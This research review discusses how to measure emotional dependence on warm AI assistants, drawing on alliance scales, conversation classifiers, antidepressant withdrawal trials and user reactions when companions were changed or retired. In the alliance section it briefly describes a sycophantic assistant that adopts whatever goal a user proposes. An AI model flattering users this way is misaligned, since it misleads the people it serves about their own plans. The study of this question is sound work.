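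Researchers also need to start measuring early. In the four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, participants first answered the questions about emotional dependence and problematic use at the end of week one (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*), so the baseline included any dependence that had formed in the first few days. People can't rate their dependence on an assistant they have never used, but researchers can ask them before the trial about the chatbots they already use.

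### Satisfaction, use and "I would miss it"

Satisfaction is easy to measure, but two reasonable questions about it can give quite different impressions. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 Belgian students and 276 members of the public who had used chatbots for mental health support. Among the students, 53% found the chatbots helpful but only 18% would recommend them. Among the public, the figures were 79% and 45%.

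Satisfaction can also rise with dependence. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, describes a survey of people who had used AI friendship apps, in which those who relied on the apps too much tended to report more well-being from the relationship. A company that judged its app by satisfaction alone might count some of its most dependent users as successes.

Minutes of use can't distinguish a grieving widower's temporary need from lasting dependence, so researchers have to ask how people rely on the AI, as *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out. Counting messages instead has the same problem, and it makes text and voice hard to compare because people may type several questions in one message but ask them one at a time when speaking.

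Retention, the share of people still using a product after a given time, is also hard to interpret. Someone who deletes an app in week five may have recovered or may have given up on it.

People would say "I would miss it" of a good colleague, so agreeing with the statement doesn't necessarily show dependence, even if it seems closer to it. Geurtzen and colleagues had this difficulty with therapy patients, whose bond with the therapist and need for contact tended to rise together. Asking what people have given up is more useful, for example with "In the past week I put off seeing someone so that I could talk to the assistant." A retired teacher who says good morning to her companion app but still plays bridge would agree that she would miss it, but not that she had put off seeing someone.

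### Whether an alliance with a machine is an alliance

Bernaerts and colleagues used the Digital Working Alliance Inventory, which has six statements and a total score from 6 to 42. The students averaged 26.4 and the public 29.1, or about 4.4 and 4.9 per statement on a scale from 1 to 7. Yet 68% of the students said they rarely talked to chatbots about their mental health. These students seem to have had little or no working relationship to rate, so some may have been rating their general opinion of ChatGPT.

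In both groups, people with higher alliance scores used chatbots more often (correlations of 0.36 and 0.26). A good alliance may keep people engaged, as a company might conclude, but people may also return to a chatbot because they depend on it, and then rate it kindly because they keep returning.

A short questionnaire saves participants time, but a trial may need more people if the scores are less reliable. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people instead of chance. The usual estimate of reliability was 0.73 among the students. Random error makes scores vary more, so a true difference of 0.2 SD would look like 0.2 × √0.73 = 0.17 SD. Detecting it would take about 392 / 0.73 = 537 people per group instead of 392. The total score also combines the parts of the alliance (goals, tasks and bond), which is a serious drawback in a trial of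 warmth. The 12-question inventory in the table has four questions on each part.

Some evidence suggests that these parts behave differently with AI. Aghakhani and Rezapour (2026), in *Like a Therapist, But Not*, collected 4.7 million posts from 47 mental health communities on Reddit and found 5,126 in which people described using AI for therapy or emotional support, or asked about it. AI models then labelled each post by whether the writer felt positive or negative about the AI, whether it helped with therapeutic tasks, whether it fitted the writer's goals, and whether the emotional bond was strong or weak.

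The researchers used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), to measure how closely these labels were related. It was 0.93 for tasks and 0.79 for goals, but only 0.12 for the bond. If half the posts were positive and half described a good fit on tasks, a V of 0.93 would mean that 96.5% of the posts with a good fit were positive, compared with 3.5% of the others. If half described a good bond instead, a V of 0.12 would mean that 56% of those posts were positive, compared with 44% of the others.

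Much of this contrast may come from how the posts were labelled, so it may be weaker evidence than it looks that warmth matters less than useful work. A post counted as a good fit on tasks if the AI was helping with things like reflection or coping. Someone who writes that an AI helps them cope will nearly always sound positive about it, so the 0.93 is close to a correlation between saying that the AI helps and liking that it helps. The bond is less closely tied to tone, because people can feel close to an AI and be unhappy about it. Posts with a strong bond and a negative tone often mentioned addiction or emotional dependence.

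The labels were also imperfect. When two of the researchers labelled the same 100 posts, they agreed only modestly on some categories (a kappa of 0.37 to 0.60, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The comparisons left out the 2,198 neutral posts and any post that didn't mention the part of the alliance in question, so the result for the bond is based on only 855 posts, compared with 2,414 for tasks. People also choose whether to post on Reddit, and someone who got a little better has less reason to post than someone with a dramatic story. The study is a good reason to report the parts of the alliance separately, but it is poor evidence about which part helps because it measured what writers felt about AI, not whether they recovered.

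A more basic objection is that people may give a chatbot high alliance scores for the wrong reasons. *From Alliance to Nexus* (2026) argues that with current systems, "agreement" on goals is mostly mirroring, because real agreement requires that the other party could have disagreed. Suppose a man tells an assistant that his goal is to win back his ex-wife by writing to her every day. A sycophantic assistant adopts the goal, and he gives it the top score for agreement. A good therapist might question the plan, and the man's rating of the therapist would dip before it recovered. Psychotherapists call such a dip a rupture, and patients often benefit from repairing it with their therapist.

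*From Alliance to Nexus* recommends measuring the alliance only with systems that can challenge users and repair ruptures, and says no current system can. That seems too strict for a trial of warmth, in which researchers need to know whether users noticed the warmth. But researchers would be unwise to compare a chatbot's scores with typical scores for human therapists as if they meant the same thing. They could also ask each user to write down what the user and the assistant are working towards, then have someone who doesn't know which group the user was in read the conversations. If the reader can't find the goal, or finds that the assistant accepted every goal the user proposed, a high alliance score deserves less weight.

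### Existing scales of AI dependence

Several questionnaires about dependence on AI already exist, and they measure rather different things. The MIT and OpenAI trial used two:

- **The nine-item Affective Dependence Scale (ADS-9)** covers emotional need. One statement, in a version for AI, is "Honestly, I always need AI chatbots to be available."
- **The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale** covers absorption and loss of control, with statements such as "I become fully absorbed when using AI chatbot."

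A newer measure is the 15-item AI Attachment Scale, which Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed in five studies with 1,259 people. According to the editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, it separately measures emotional closeness, social substitution (using AI in place of human contact) and normative regard (thinking that AI deserves respect or moral consideration). Social substitution is the most useful part for a trial of dependence, because closeness may only mean that the warmth worked, and a person can respect an AI without needing it. Reporting only the total score would hide these differences. The LLM-D12 scale is also useful because it separates depending on AI for tasks from depending on it as a relationship.

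*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, August 2026) raised doubts about whether such scales capture what people mean by dependence. The study surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent on AI chatbots, but on average even they disagreed with the statements in the dependence scales. Their median answer to "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" was 1 out of 5, the strongest disagreement.

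The participants' descriptions help explain the gap. They wrote about turning to AI first for everything, saving effort, and handing over schoolwork and decisions. One felt a need to consult a chatbot before deciding anything, and others felt their abilities were fading. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship, so most had little reason to agree with statements about emotional need. They may have given up some judgement without any craving, which the emotional scales would largely miss.

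Still, people who called themselves more dependent tended to agree more with several of the statements, with correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.5. The scales may therefore put people in roughly the right order while making nearly everyone look independent. That matters less when a trial compares two groups' average scores than when it counts how many people are "dependent". We also can't tell from the study how well the scales work for people who use AI mainly for comfort.

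People who called themselves dependent on chatbots typically used them several times a day, while the others used them several times a week (a correlation of 0.53 between frequency and self-rated dependence). Session length did not distinguish the two groups. This is a reason to record how often people open an assistant as well as how long they stay. However, the correlation doesn't prove that frequent use is dependence, because many participants considered frequent use part of being "dependent" and may have rated themselves accordingly.

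### Rewording the Care Dependency Questionnaire

The Care Dependency Questionnaire has an advantage over the emotional scales because one of its subscales measures reliance on someone else's decisions. The table shows how researchers might adapt one statement from each subscale.

| Statement about a therapist | Version for an AI | Possible misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|
| "I need advice from my therapist when I have to make a decision." | "I need the assistant's advice before I can make a personal decision." | Without the word "personal", people might think of choosing a restaurant. |
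| "I dread ending the contact with my therapist at the end of the treatment." | "I dread losing access to the assistant." | Therapy has a planned end. Someone who expects to keep the assistant for life may never have thought about losing it. |
| "Only my therapist can help me with my problems." | "Only this assistant can help me with my problems." | Someone who can't afford a therapist may agree because it is nearly true. |

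The last statement is ambiguous in another way, because "this assistant" could mean one particular companion or any chatbot. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* suggests that difficulty adapting to the loss of a particular AI relationship might predict lasting distress better than dependence on AI in general. Researchers could test this hypothesis by adding the statement "Another AI system would help me just as well." They should also ask which other kinds of help each person can get.

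Testing whether the questionnaire still works after "therapist" is changed to "assistant" could take a year. Researchers should first ask perhaps 20 users to explain aloud what each statement means to them. Several hundred more users should then answer the whole questionnaire, along with the bond questions from the alliance inventory. Researchers can use factor analysis to check whether the statements form the expected groups, and whether need for contact is separate from liking the assistant. They should analyse all the statements together to detect any overlap between subscales, such as the overlap Schwab found. Some users should answer again two weeks later, to show how much scores vary when nothing important has changed.

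A trial of warmth also needs the statements to work the same way in the warm and plain groups, which psychologists call measurement invariance. Suppose both groups are equally dependent, but users of the warm assistant think "dread" is a natural word for how they would feel about losing it, while users of the plain one think the word is silly. The warm group might then score 1 point higher on that statement alone, which would raise its average on a six-statement subscale by 0.17 points. If the SD is 1.2 points, that is a false difference of 0.14 SD in a trial meant to detect a true difference of 0.2 SD. Researchers can check for this by comparing how people in the two groups answer each statement when they answered the others similarly.

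The hardest test is whether scores on the questionnaire predict anything besides scores on other questionnaires. Among people whose symptoms were equally severe beforehand, those with high scores should find it harder to manage when their access to the AI ends. If they don't, the scores may only measure fondness for the AI or hopelessness.

### What people do and write

People can be poor judges of how they use AI. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites research on students in which 92.9% treated AI as a companion in their conversations, but only 11.8% acknowledged using it for companionship. The gap depends on what the researchers counted as companionship, since a student who tells a chatbot "thanks, you're a lifesaver" may be right that it isn't a companion. Even so, the gap is a good reason to look at conversations as well as questionnaires.

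In the largest such analysis, from OpenAI, Phang and colleagues wrote 25 classifiers, which are instructions for an AI model to check a conversation for one sign. Five check for broad themes: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and possible dependence. If one of these detects its theme, narrower classifiers check for details, such as whether the user seeks support or the assistant uses a pet name. No human read the conversations. The researchers analysed over 3 million conversations according to one version of the paper, and over 4 million according to the version on the MIT Media Lab's page for the study.

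The researchers focused on people who had ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode on at least one day. Among about 6,000 of these who mostly spoke English, the majority almost never triggered most of the classifiers. The top tenth of users triggered classifiers regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would therefore hide the people who matter most. Over time, most users' rates stayed level or fell, but a small group's rose. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model or events in these users' lives had caused the rise.

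Phang and colleagues also compared the classifiers' results with survey answers. Among the about 400 respondents with enough conversations in English, those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the main classifiers more often. This result is encouraging, but considering ChatGPT a friend isn't the same as depending on it. The classifier for possible dependence detects hints that someone relies on the model for emotional support or validation, but it can't show whether that person has stopped phoning other people.

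Researchers who used these classifiers in a trial of warmth would need to take two precautions. First, they should count only matches in users' messages. Several of the classifiers look for affection in the assistant's messages, and a warm assistant would trigger those whatever its users felt. Second, they should allow for conversation length. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, a narrower classifier checked each message or exchange and flagged the whole conversation if it found one match. If such a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, it will wrongly flag about 5% of conversations with 5 messages but 39% of those with 50. If people talked to a warm assistant for longer, it would therefore seem to create more dependence even if it created none. Measuring the share of messages flagged avoids most of this problem.

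In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. At that rate, a trial with 784 ordinary users would include about one such person, so researchers should compare average scores instead of counting severe cases. OpenAI also began testing how often its models reply badly to people who seem emotionally reliant. Because this test measures the assistant's behavior, it would help researchers check that their four versions behave as intended, but it would not show whether users are becoming dependent.

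A more detailed scheme separates how people rely on an AI from whether it harms them. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, studied 114 conversation histories donated by 110 users of Character.AI and Replika. They found at least one of 14 behaviours related to overreliance in 63.2% of the histories, but signs of harm linked to the AI in only 10.5%. The most frequent behaviour, sharing details of one's private life, made up over a third of all instances. Disclosure is also one of the main ways warmth could help people, so the total count of these behaviours might rise in a trial because the warmth is helping.

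AI models could detect 12 of the 14 behaviours reasonably well. The two they missed, saying that one doesn't need to talk to others and returning compulsively, are closer to dependence than most of the rest. People had mentioned the first only five times and the second only once, so the models had very few examples to find. The tests were also easier than real life because the behaviour was more common, appearing in one message in five. If a detector caught 90% of real cases and wrongly flagged 5% of other messages, 82% of its flags would be correct in a test like this. If only one message in 100 contained the behaviour, about 15% of its flags would be correct.

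Conversations also reveal little about what people would do if the AI were wrong. To measure surrendered judgement directly, researchers could ask people to make a harmless decision, show them the assistant's advice, and let them change their minds. Say a woman plans to spend £40 on a colleague's leaving present, the assistant suggests an extravagant £100, and she settles on £70. She has moved £30 of the £60 towards the advice, or half way. If users of the warm assistant move further towards bad advice than users of the plain one, but no further towards good advice, warmth has probably made them less critical. Like the task in which Kirk and colleagues let people say goodbye to their AI, this measures behaviour, but one small decision may be a poor guide to how someone would decide whether to leave a job.

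A short daily question such as "Who did you talk to today about something that mattered to you?" would measure people's social lives outside the AI more accurately than asking them to recall a whole month. It would also show whether the separated woman still confides in her sister.

### Attachment, addiction or neither

The names of these scales suggest that people can become attached or addicted to AI, but psychologists disagree about both. A 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* that the reviewers concluded that people form meaningful bonds with these systems, but that the studies don't establish true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

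The reviewers' case is mainly about what researchers have measured. Attachment in the strict sense has four functions: closeness, a safe haven, a secure base and distress at separation. One of the 12 studies surveyed students who used Replika and found that 90% felt moderate or high social support from it, but feeling supported isn't the same as any of these functions. Addiction likewise requires more than frequent use or a wish for reassurance. The person must lose control of the habit, let it crowd out other priorities or continue despite real harm.

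In *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) make a similar objection to "ChatGPT addiction", arguing that there is too little evidence of negative consequences or impaired functioning. Questions borrowed from drug research can easily mislead here. Needing more and more alcohol for the same effect is a symptom of addiction, but someone who uses a chatbot more each month may only have found more uses for it.

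Julian De Freitas argues that attachment theory is the right framework for AI companions, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*. De Freitas describes companions as targets of both attachment and caregiving, so users may want to look after them as well as be comforted by them. Other researchers speak of addiction. *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* (Petrova, 2026) reports on an analysis of online forums that distinguished three types, each of which seemed to need a different recovery strategy. Forum posts can show that some people struggle to stop using chatbots, but not how common that is or whether the chatbot caused it.

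The reviewers seem right that nobody has yet demonstrated attachment or addiction by strict standards, but their review is weak evidence that neither exists. It covered only 12 studies, two of them preprints, and the reviewers didn't claim it was exhaustive. The records of the original search were lost, so nobody can repeat it exactly. If researchers haven't measured the four functions properly, we should expect them to have found no attachment even if it exists.

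A trial doesn't have to settle this dispute, because people can be dependent without being attached or addicted. The man who asks an assistant every week whether he may say no to his mother might feel neither affection for it nor any craving. If researchers do measure attachment, they should report its four functions separately. Otherwise a user who has found a secure base could get the same total score as one who panics whenever the assistant is unavailable.

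## Testing what happens when access ends

Questionnaires and chat logs can provide signs that someone depends on an assistant, but the most direct test is to take it away. While people have access, benefit and dependence are hard to tell apart because both can produce daily use, high ratings and a better mood. The difference should show once access ends. If an assistant's warmth helped the separated woman to confide in people and handle her evenings, she should keep most of that improvement after losing access. If it made her dependent, she should show distress or craving, or cope worse than she did before she started using the assistant.

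The test is informative but not conclusive. Someone who gets worse without an assistant may have lost something useful, like a person who has lost their glasses, and someone who is sad for a week may only have been fond of it.

### Four reactions to losing an assistant

Suppose the woman's assistant closes for good on a Friday, and a week later she is sleeping badly and scores 13 on the PHQ-9, up from 10. At least four things could explain this:

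| Reaction | Likely timing | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Brief grief | Starts at once and eases over weeks, perhaps in waves | She is sad about this assistant in particular, but still works, eats and sees people. |
| Withdrawal | Starts within days and fades without treatment | She is restless, keeps reaching for her phone, and has symptoms she didn't have before she used the assistant. |
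| Return of the original problem | Often weeks or months later | Her old depression comes back, with the symptoms she had after the separation. |
| Loss of a still-useful aid | Whenever she next needs the help, for as long as she needs it | She can't do one particular thing, such as the breathing exercise it guided, and a recording of the exercise solves the problem. |

The timings are guesses based on drugs and bereavement, because nobody has established them for AI. The reactions can also overlap. *Frictionless Love* defines withdrawal from an AI companion partly as anxiety when the interaction stops, but anxiety is also common in grief and depression. Some distress at separation is also a normal part of attachment, so researchers need to ask about craving and daily functioning as well as sadness.

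They also need two comparison groups, one that keeps the assistant and one that never had it. Say that people who keep it average 8 on the PHQ-9 and people who never had it average 11. The scores of those who lost it could then follow several patterns:

| One week after losing access | Twelve weeks after | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | A durable gain with little reaction |
| 12 | 8 | Grief or withdrawal that passed, and a durable gain |
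| 10 | 11 | A benefit that lasted only as long as access |
| 13 | 13 | Lasting harm, since they are worse off than if they had never started |

Researchers who measured only at one week would confuse the second pattern with the fourth. Without the group that never had an assistant, they couldn't tell the third from the fourth.

### How randomised withdrawal works

In randomised withdrawal, people who already use something continue or stop by chance. A trial of supportive AI might have four stages.

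1. **Run-in.** Researchers randomly assign people to a warm assistant, a plain one or none, and those with an assistant use it for eight weeks. Everyone answers the questionnaires at the start and the end.
2. **Second random assignment.** Chance decides which users continue, taper or stop. Those who taper might go from three sessions a week to two, then one, then none, over a month.
3. **Repeated measurement.** For two weeks everyone answers a few questions a day about mood, sleep, the urge to open the assistant and whom they talked to. After that they fill in the PHQ-9 weekly.
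4. **Follow-up.** Researchers measure symptoms, coping and social contact again after three and six months, and record who has gone back to an AI.

To test the effect of warmth, researchers should compare how stopping affects users of the warm and plain assistants. If stopping raises depression scores by 3 points among users of the warm assistant and by 1 point among users of the plain one, the warmth accounts for the 2-point difference. Some of that difference could come from losing a benefit that only the warm group had, so the study still needs a group without an assistant.

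The taper shows whether the problem is losing the assistant or losing it suddenly. In *No Time to Say Goodbye*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) had 26 people interact with an AI companion that ended the interaction with or without advance notice. Those who had notice felt less loss, and the difference was larger among people who had bonded more with the companion. The experiment was tiny and nobody had an established relationship to lose, but its result is a reason to give everyone in a withdrawal trial the same notice. Researchers should also time the measurements from each person's last session, because people who taper finish later and have had less time to recover by any given date.

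Participants whose access ends will know it, and may resent losing what others have kept. One remedy is to tell everyone at the start that each person's access will end on a randomly chosen date two to six months away. The comparison group then consists of people who will also lose access, but later.

Following people up after a trial doesn't test the effect of losing access unless some of them were randomly assigned to keep it. Shoshani and colleagues included a three-month follow-up in their trial of Kai, but they didn't randomly assign users to keep or lose the chatbot. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, everyone lost access at the same time, so their separation distress couldn't be compared with that of people who kept access.

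### Stopping therapy and stopping medication

Depression researchers have withdrawn treatments to find out whether the benefits last. In *Prevention of Relapse Following Cognitive Therapy vs Medications*, Hollon, DeRubeis and colleagues (2005) randomly assigned people with moderate to severe depression to 16 weeks of treatment, 60 to cognitive therapy and 120 to antidepressants. About 58% of each group responded, and these 104 people entered the next stage. The 35 who had responded to therapy stopped it, apart from up to three booster sessions over the following year. The researchers randomly assigned the 69 medication responders to keep taking their drug or switch to a placebo over four to six weeks, without patients or psychiatrists knowing who had switched.

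| After responding to treatment | Relapsed within 12 months |
|---|---|
| Stopped cognitive therapy | 30.8% |
| Continued medication | 47.2% |
| Switched from medication to placebo | 76.2% |

Cognitive therapy seems to have given patients a lasting benefit that medication did not. The difference between patients who stopped therapy and those who continued medication could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups that stopped treatment is hard to dismiss. A later meta-analysis of 16 trials, *The effect of CBT and its modifications for relapse prevention*, also found that CBT roughly halved recovered patients' risk of a new episode in the first year.

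Therapy and medication may help different kinds of people, so the two groups of responders weren't necessarily comparable. Hollon and colleagues therefore also counted everyone assigned to each treatment. Of those assigned to therapy, 37.3% responded and stayed well for the year, compared with 16.4% of those assigned to medication followed by placebo. A trial of AI needs the same precaution, because people who dislike a plain assistant may leave during the run-in, and those who remain will be unusually easy to please.

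Nearly half of the people who continued medication still relapsed. This suggests that if a company closed a chatbot and 47% of its recovered users became depressed again within a year, we might blame the closure for many relapses that could have happened anyway.

Hollon and colleagues don't know why the effect of therapy lasts. They note that therapists taught patients from the start to "do the therapy for themselves", through homework and by preparing for problems likely to come up afterwards. This fits Wampold's view that people need to credit their recovery to their own efforts. The result isn't evidence for warmth, since patients received the exercises and the therapist's kindness together. To adapt the design to AI, researchers could give users the same exercises through either a warm assistant or a plain one for 16 weeks, withdraw both assistants, and compare relapse over the next year.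 If fewer users of the warm assistant relapsed, its warmth would have helped produce a lasting benefit.

### Withdrawal that looks like relapse

The 2021 ANTLER trial tested what happens when people stop antidepressants they have taken for a long time, usually years. Lewis, Marston and colleagues report it in *Trial of Discontinuation vs Maintenance of Antidepressants in Primary Care*. They recruited 478 patients from 150 English general practices. All the patients felt well enough to consider stopping. Half continued their medication, while the other half tapered off over about two months and then took identical-looking placebo capsules. Within a year, 56% of those who stopped had relapsed, compared with 39% of those who continued.

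Some of these relapses may have been withdrawal. To count as relapsed, a patient had to report low mood or loss of enjoyment, plus at least one other symptom such as tiredness, poor concentration or bad sleep, with a symptom lasting two weeks. Stopping an antidepressant can itself cause low mood, tiredness and bad sleep. The two also followed a similar course:

| Average difference between those who stopped and those who continued | 12 weeks | 26 weeks | 39 weeks | 52 weeks |
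|---|---|---|---|---|
| New or worse withdrawal symptoms (0 to 15) | 1.87 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| Depression on the PHQ-9 (0 to 27) | 2.16 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The gap was widest at 12 weeks, when most people in the stopping group were about a month past their last scheduled dose. It then closed, as expected if withdrawal had caused it and the body was adjusting. But 39% of the stopping group had gone back to an antidepressant by the end of the year, which could also have closed the gap. Medical Xpress (2021) reports that only half of those who relapsed after stopping chose to go back, and that the researchers thought some relapses and possible withdrawal symptoms might have been fairly mild.

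Hollon and colleagues tried to avoid this confusion by requiring three weeks of symptoms, instead of two, to count a relapse in the first month. Three weeks may be too short, because ANTLER's patients still had extra withdrawal symptoms a month after their last dose.

Researchers can also easily mistake withdrawal from an AI companion for a lasting need for it. The PHQ-9 covers the past two weeks, so a man who sleeps badly and feels low for two weeks after losing his companion could pass the threshold for probable depression and be fine by the end of the month. Researchers should ask when each symptom began and whether he had it before he ever used the companion, and should keep measuring for at least three months. Giving the companion back wouldn't distinguish withdrawal from the loss of a useful aid, because it would relieve both. Waiting is more informative, since withdrawal should fade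 while the need for an aid should not.

ANTLER's patients were also self-selected. Only 6% of those the researchers invited replied, and everyone who took part was already thinking of stopping their antidepressants. A similar trial of AI would attract users who suspected they could manage without it, so its results would probably understate how hard stopping is for other users.

Advising people to stop may not work. In *Withdrawal of unnecessary antidepressant medication*, only 6% of patients encouraged to stop did so, compared with 8% of controls. The encouraged group also relapsed more often (26% against 13%), but the difference was not associated with actually stopping. It may be due to chance, or the suggestion to stop may have unsettled people. Either way, researchers need to check whether people who are supposed to lose access to an assistant actually do.

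### Habit and self-control

A person may use an assistant too much without being distressed when it is gone. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports a social media experiment that separated two reasons for overuse. The first is habit formation, in which using something now makes people use it more later. The second is a self-control problem, in which people intend to cut down and then don't. The economists ran the experiment in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults and six platforms, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube (Hamilton Project, Brookings Institution, 2026).

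To test for habit, the economists paid people to reduce their social media use for three weeks. Use stayed lower after the payments stopped, whereas it should have returned to normal if it depended only on what people wanted each day. To test for self-control problems, they let people set limits on their own future screen time. People who had this option used their phones substantially less, although someone who always does what they planned would not need a limit. The economists estimate that habit and poor self-control together account for about a third of social media use.

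Researchers could easily run both tests on an assistant. Suppose people use it for an average of 60 minutes a day, and researchers pay half of them to cut down for three weeks. If the paid group averages 45 minutes a day a month after the payments end, while the others still average 60, habit probably accounted for a quarter of the original use. Researchers could also offer a separate random group a daily limit that users set the night before. If people comfortable with their use ignore the limit and others cut their time by half, those who cut back had been talking to the assistant more than they wanted to.

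But the tests would miss some kinds of dependence. The man who asks an assistant once a week whether he may say no to his mother would set no limit, because he doesn't want to cut down. A lasting fall in use is also ambiguous. A user who was paid to stay away may have lost a habit, or she may have called her sister and found that she enjoys her company. Researchers could tell these apart by asking about social contact as well as minutes of use.

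### Two weeks without ChatGPT

No trial appears to have randomly withdrawn a companion app or therapy chatbot from people who already relied on it for emotional support. The closest experiment involved a general assistant. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The one-day group was a good control because everyone had to stop and participants couldn't easily guess which result the researchers hoped for.

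People who stopped using AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the control group, by 0.10 SD, and saw more people in person. Two weeks after they could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD. During the break, some asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of ChatGPT. The emotional state and general well-being of those who stopped did not differ significantly from the control group's. There was therefore no sign of widespread withdrawal distress, though Zhao and colleagues report no measure of craving.

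This supports the idea that AI can crowd out other people, and suggests it can do so without much of a bond. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of participants, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Convenience alone may therefore be enough to stop someone ringing her sister. If so, making assistants less warm wouldn't solve that part of the problem.

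We can conclude much less about emotional support. Everyone in the trial had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, and someone who couldn't face a night without her AI companion would probably have refused. The effect on loneliness was also a third of the size the trial was designed to detect. About 86% of the two-week group finished the main part of the study, compared with 74% of the controls, perhaps because the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the controls less than $6. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the uneven dropout, but adjustment can't fully make up for missing answers.

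The trial also shows how hard it is to keep people away from AI. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites, and the researchers checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. Even so, 19% of those who finished the two-week condition had broken the rule at least once. The researchers would also have missed anyone who used a different chatbot on a phone and didn't admit it.

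In a follow-up on habit two weeks after the ban ended, the two-week group reported using AI less than the controls did, but among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in actual use was not significant. Researchers who test for habit should rely on logs where they can.

### When companies change or retire a companion

Companies have ended or altered many AI relationships without any trial. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role play from its companions, though users could still talk to them. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) reported in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* that many users felt a different person had replaced their companion, and that this feeling predicted mourning.

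A later study by De Freitas and colleagues compared this with OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o by GPT-5 in August 2025. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that they classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forums. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% on the Replika forums and about 15% on the ChatGPT forums also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

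The Decoder reports that OpenAI made GPT-4o available again after protests under the hashtag #Keep4o, then scheduled its final shutdown for 13 February 2026. Before that date, some users were building their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). Participants in a withdrawal trial might also build replacements, so researchers would need to ask them whether they had.

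Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, looked for a pattern across many such events. They listed 30 and analysed 19, using about 7 million Reddit posts and comments. For each event, they used data from the previous 90 days and from three unrelated forums to estimate how the forum would have continued without it. The odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1%. The odds of suicidal expression rose by 11.5%, but that estimate was uncertain enough to include no change. These are relative increases, so if 2% of posts had contained suicidal expression beforehand, the figure would rise to about 2.2%.

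Reactions were worse when a company took away something users needed to continue the relationship, or gave them no practical help, such as a way to export their conversations. Without such help, the odds that a post expressed loneliness rose by a further 49%. That gap shrank by nearly 4% a day. At that rate it would have disappeared after about ten days, which looks more like a short-lived reaction than lasting harm. But the study followed each forum for only two weeks, and the loneliest people may have stopped posting.

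Individual accounts can be more alarming. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) quotes a young user who woke to find a companion site unavailable and had a panic attack. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), teenagers who tried to quit Character.AI described feeling sad, anxious or incomplete. One teenager felt they had abandoned the characters, a feeling closer to guilt than to craving.

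There is little doubt that some people suffer when a companion changes. But nobody assigned these users to lose it, so several other conclusions don't follow:

- **We can't tell how common the distress is.** Upset users are more likely to post, and Do and colleagues mostly chose events that had already provoked a documented negative reaction.
- **We can't tell whether individuals got worse.** The people who posted after an update may not be the people who posted before it.
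- **We can't blame warmth.** GPT-5 was reportedly both colder and less sycophantic than the model it replaced, so its users lost kindness and flattery together. Replika's users lost erotic role play.
- **We can't tell whether the companion created the need.** De Freitas points out that the most upset users may have had fewer friends offline to begin with.

Like these updates, a randomised trial could switch some users from the warm version to the plain one rather than remove the assistant. Everything else, including the exercises, the memory and the constant availability, would stay the same, so any decline would come from the loss of warmth or the shock of the change. Switching another group from the plain version to the warm one would help show how much is due to change itself.

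### The ethics of taking support away

A withdrawal trial can harm people by giving them an assistant that may make them dependent, and again by taking it away. Researchers can avoid the first harm by recruiting people who already use an assistant, but these people have chosen to keep using it and may not resemble new users. Researchers who recruit new users should tell them beforehand that access will end and that some people may find this hard. Hollon and colleagues' patients all knew when they consented that they might lose their treatment soon after it began to work.

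Removing support from distressed people is harder to justify. ANTLER's researchers accepted only patients who had recovered, and excluded two drugs known for severe withdrawal symptoms. A cautious AI trial would likewise exclude anyone who is suicidal or has nobody else to turn to. But these are the users whose dependence matters most, so a reassuring result wouldn't apply to them. Researchers could start with a three-day pause and extend it to two weeks only if the first participants coped.

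Before the trial starts, researchers need to write rules for when to intervene. For example, if someone's PHQ-9 score rises by 5 points to 10 or more and stays there for two weeks, a clinician could call and offer to restore access. If a participant shows any sign of suicidal thoughts, a person should contact them the same day. An independent committee, like the one that monitored ANTLER, should also be able to stop the whole trial if one group is clearly coming to harm. Researchers should record every restored account as a trial outcome, because these cases are some of the best evidence of how losing the assistant affects people.

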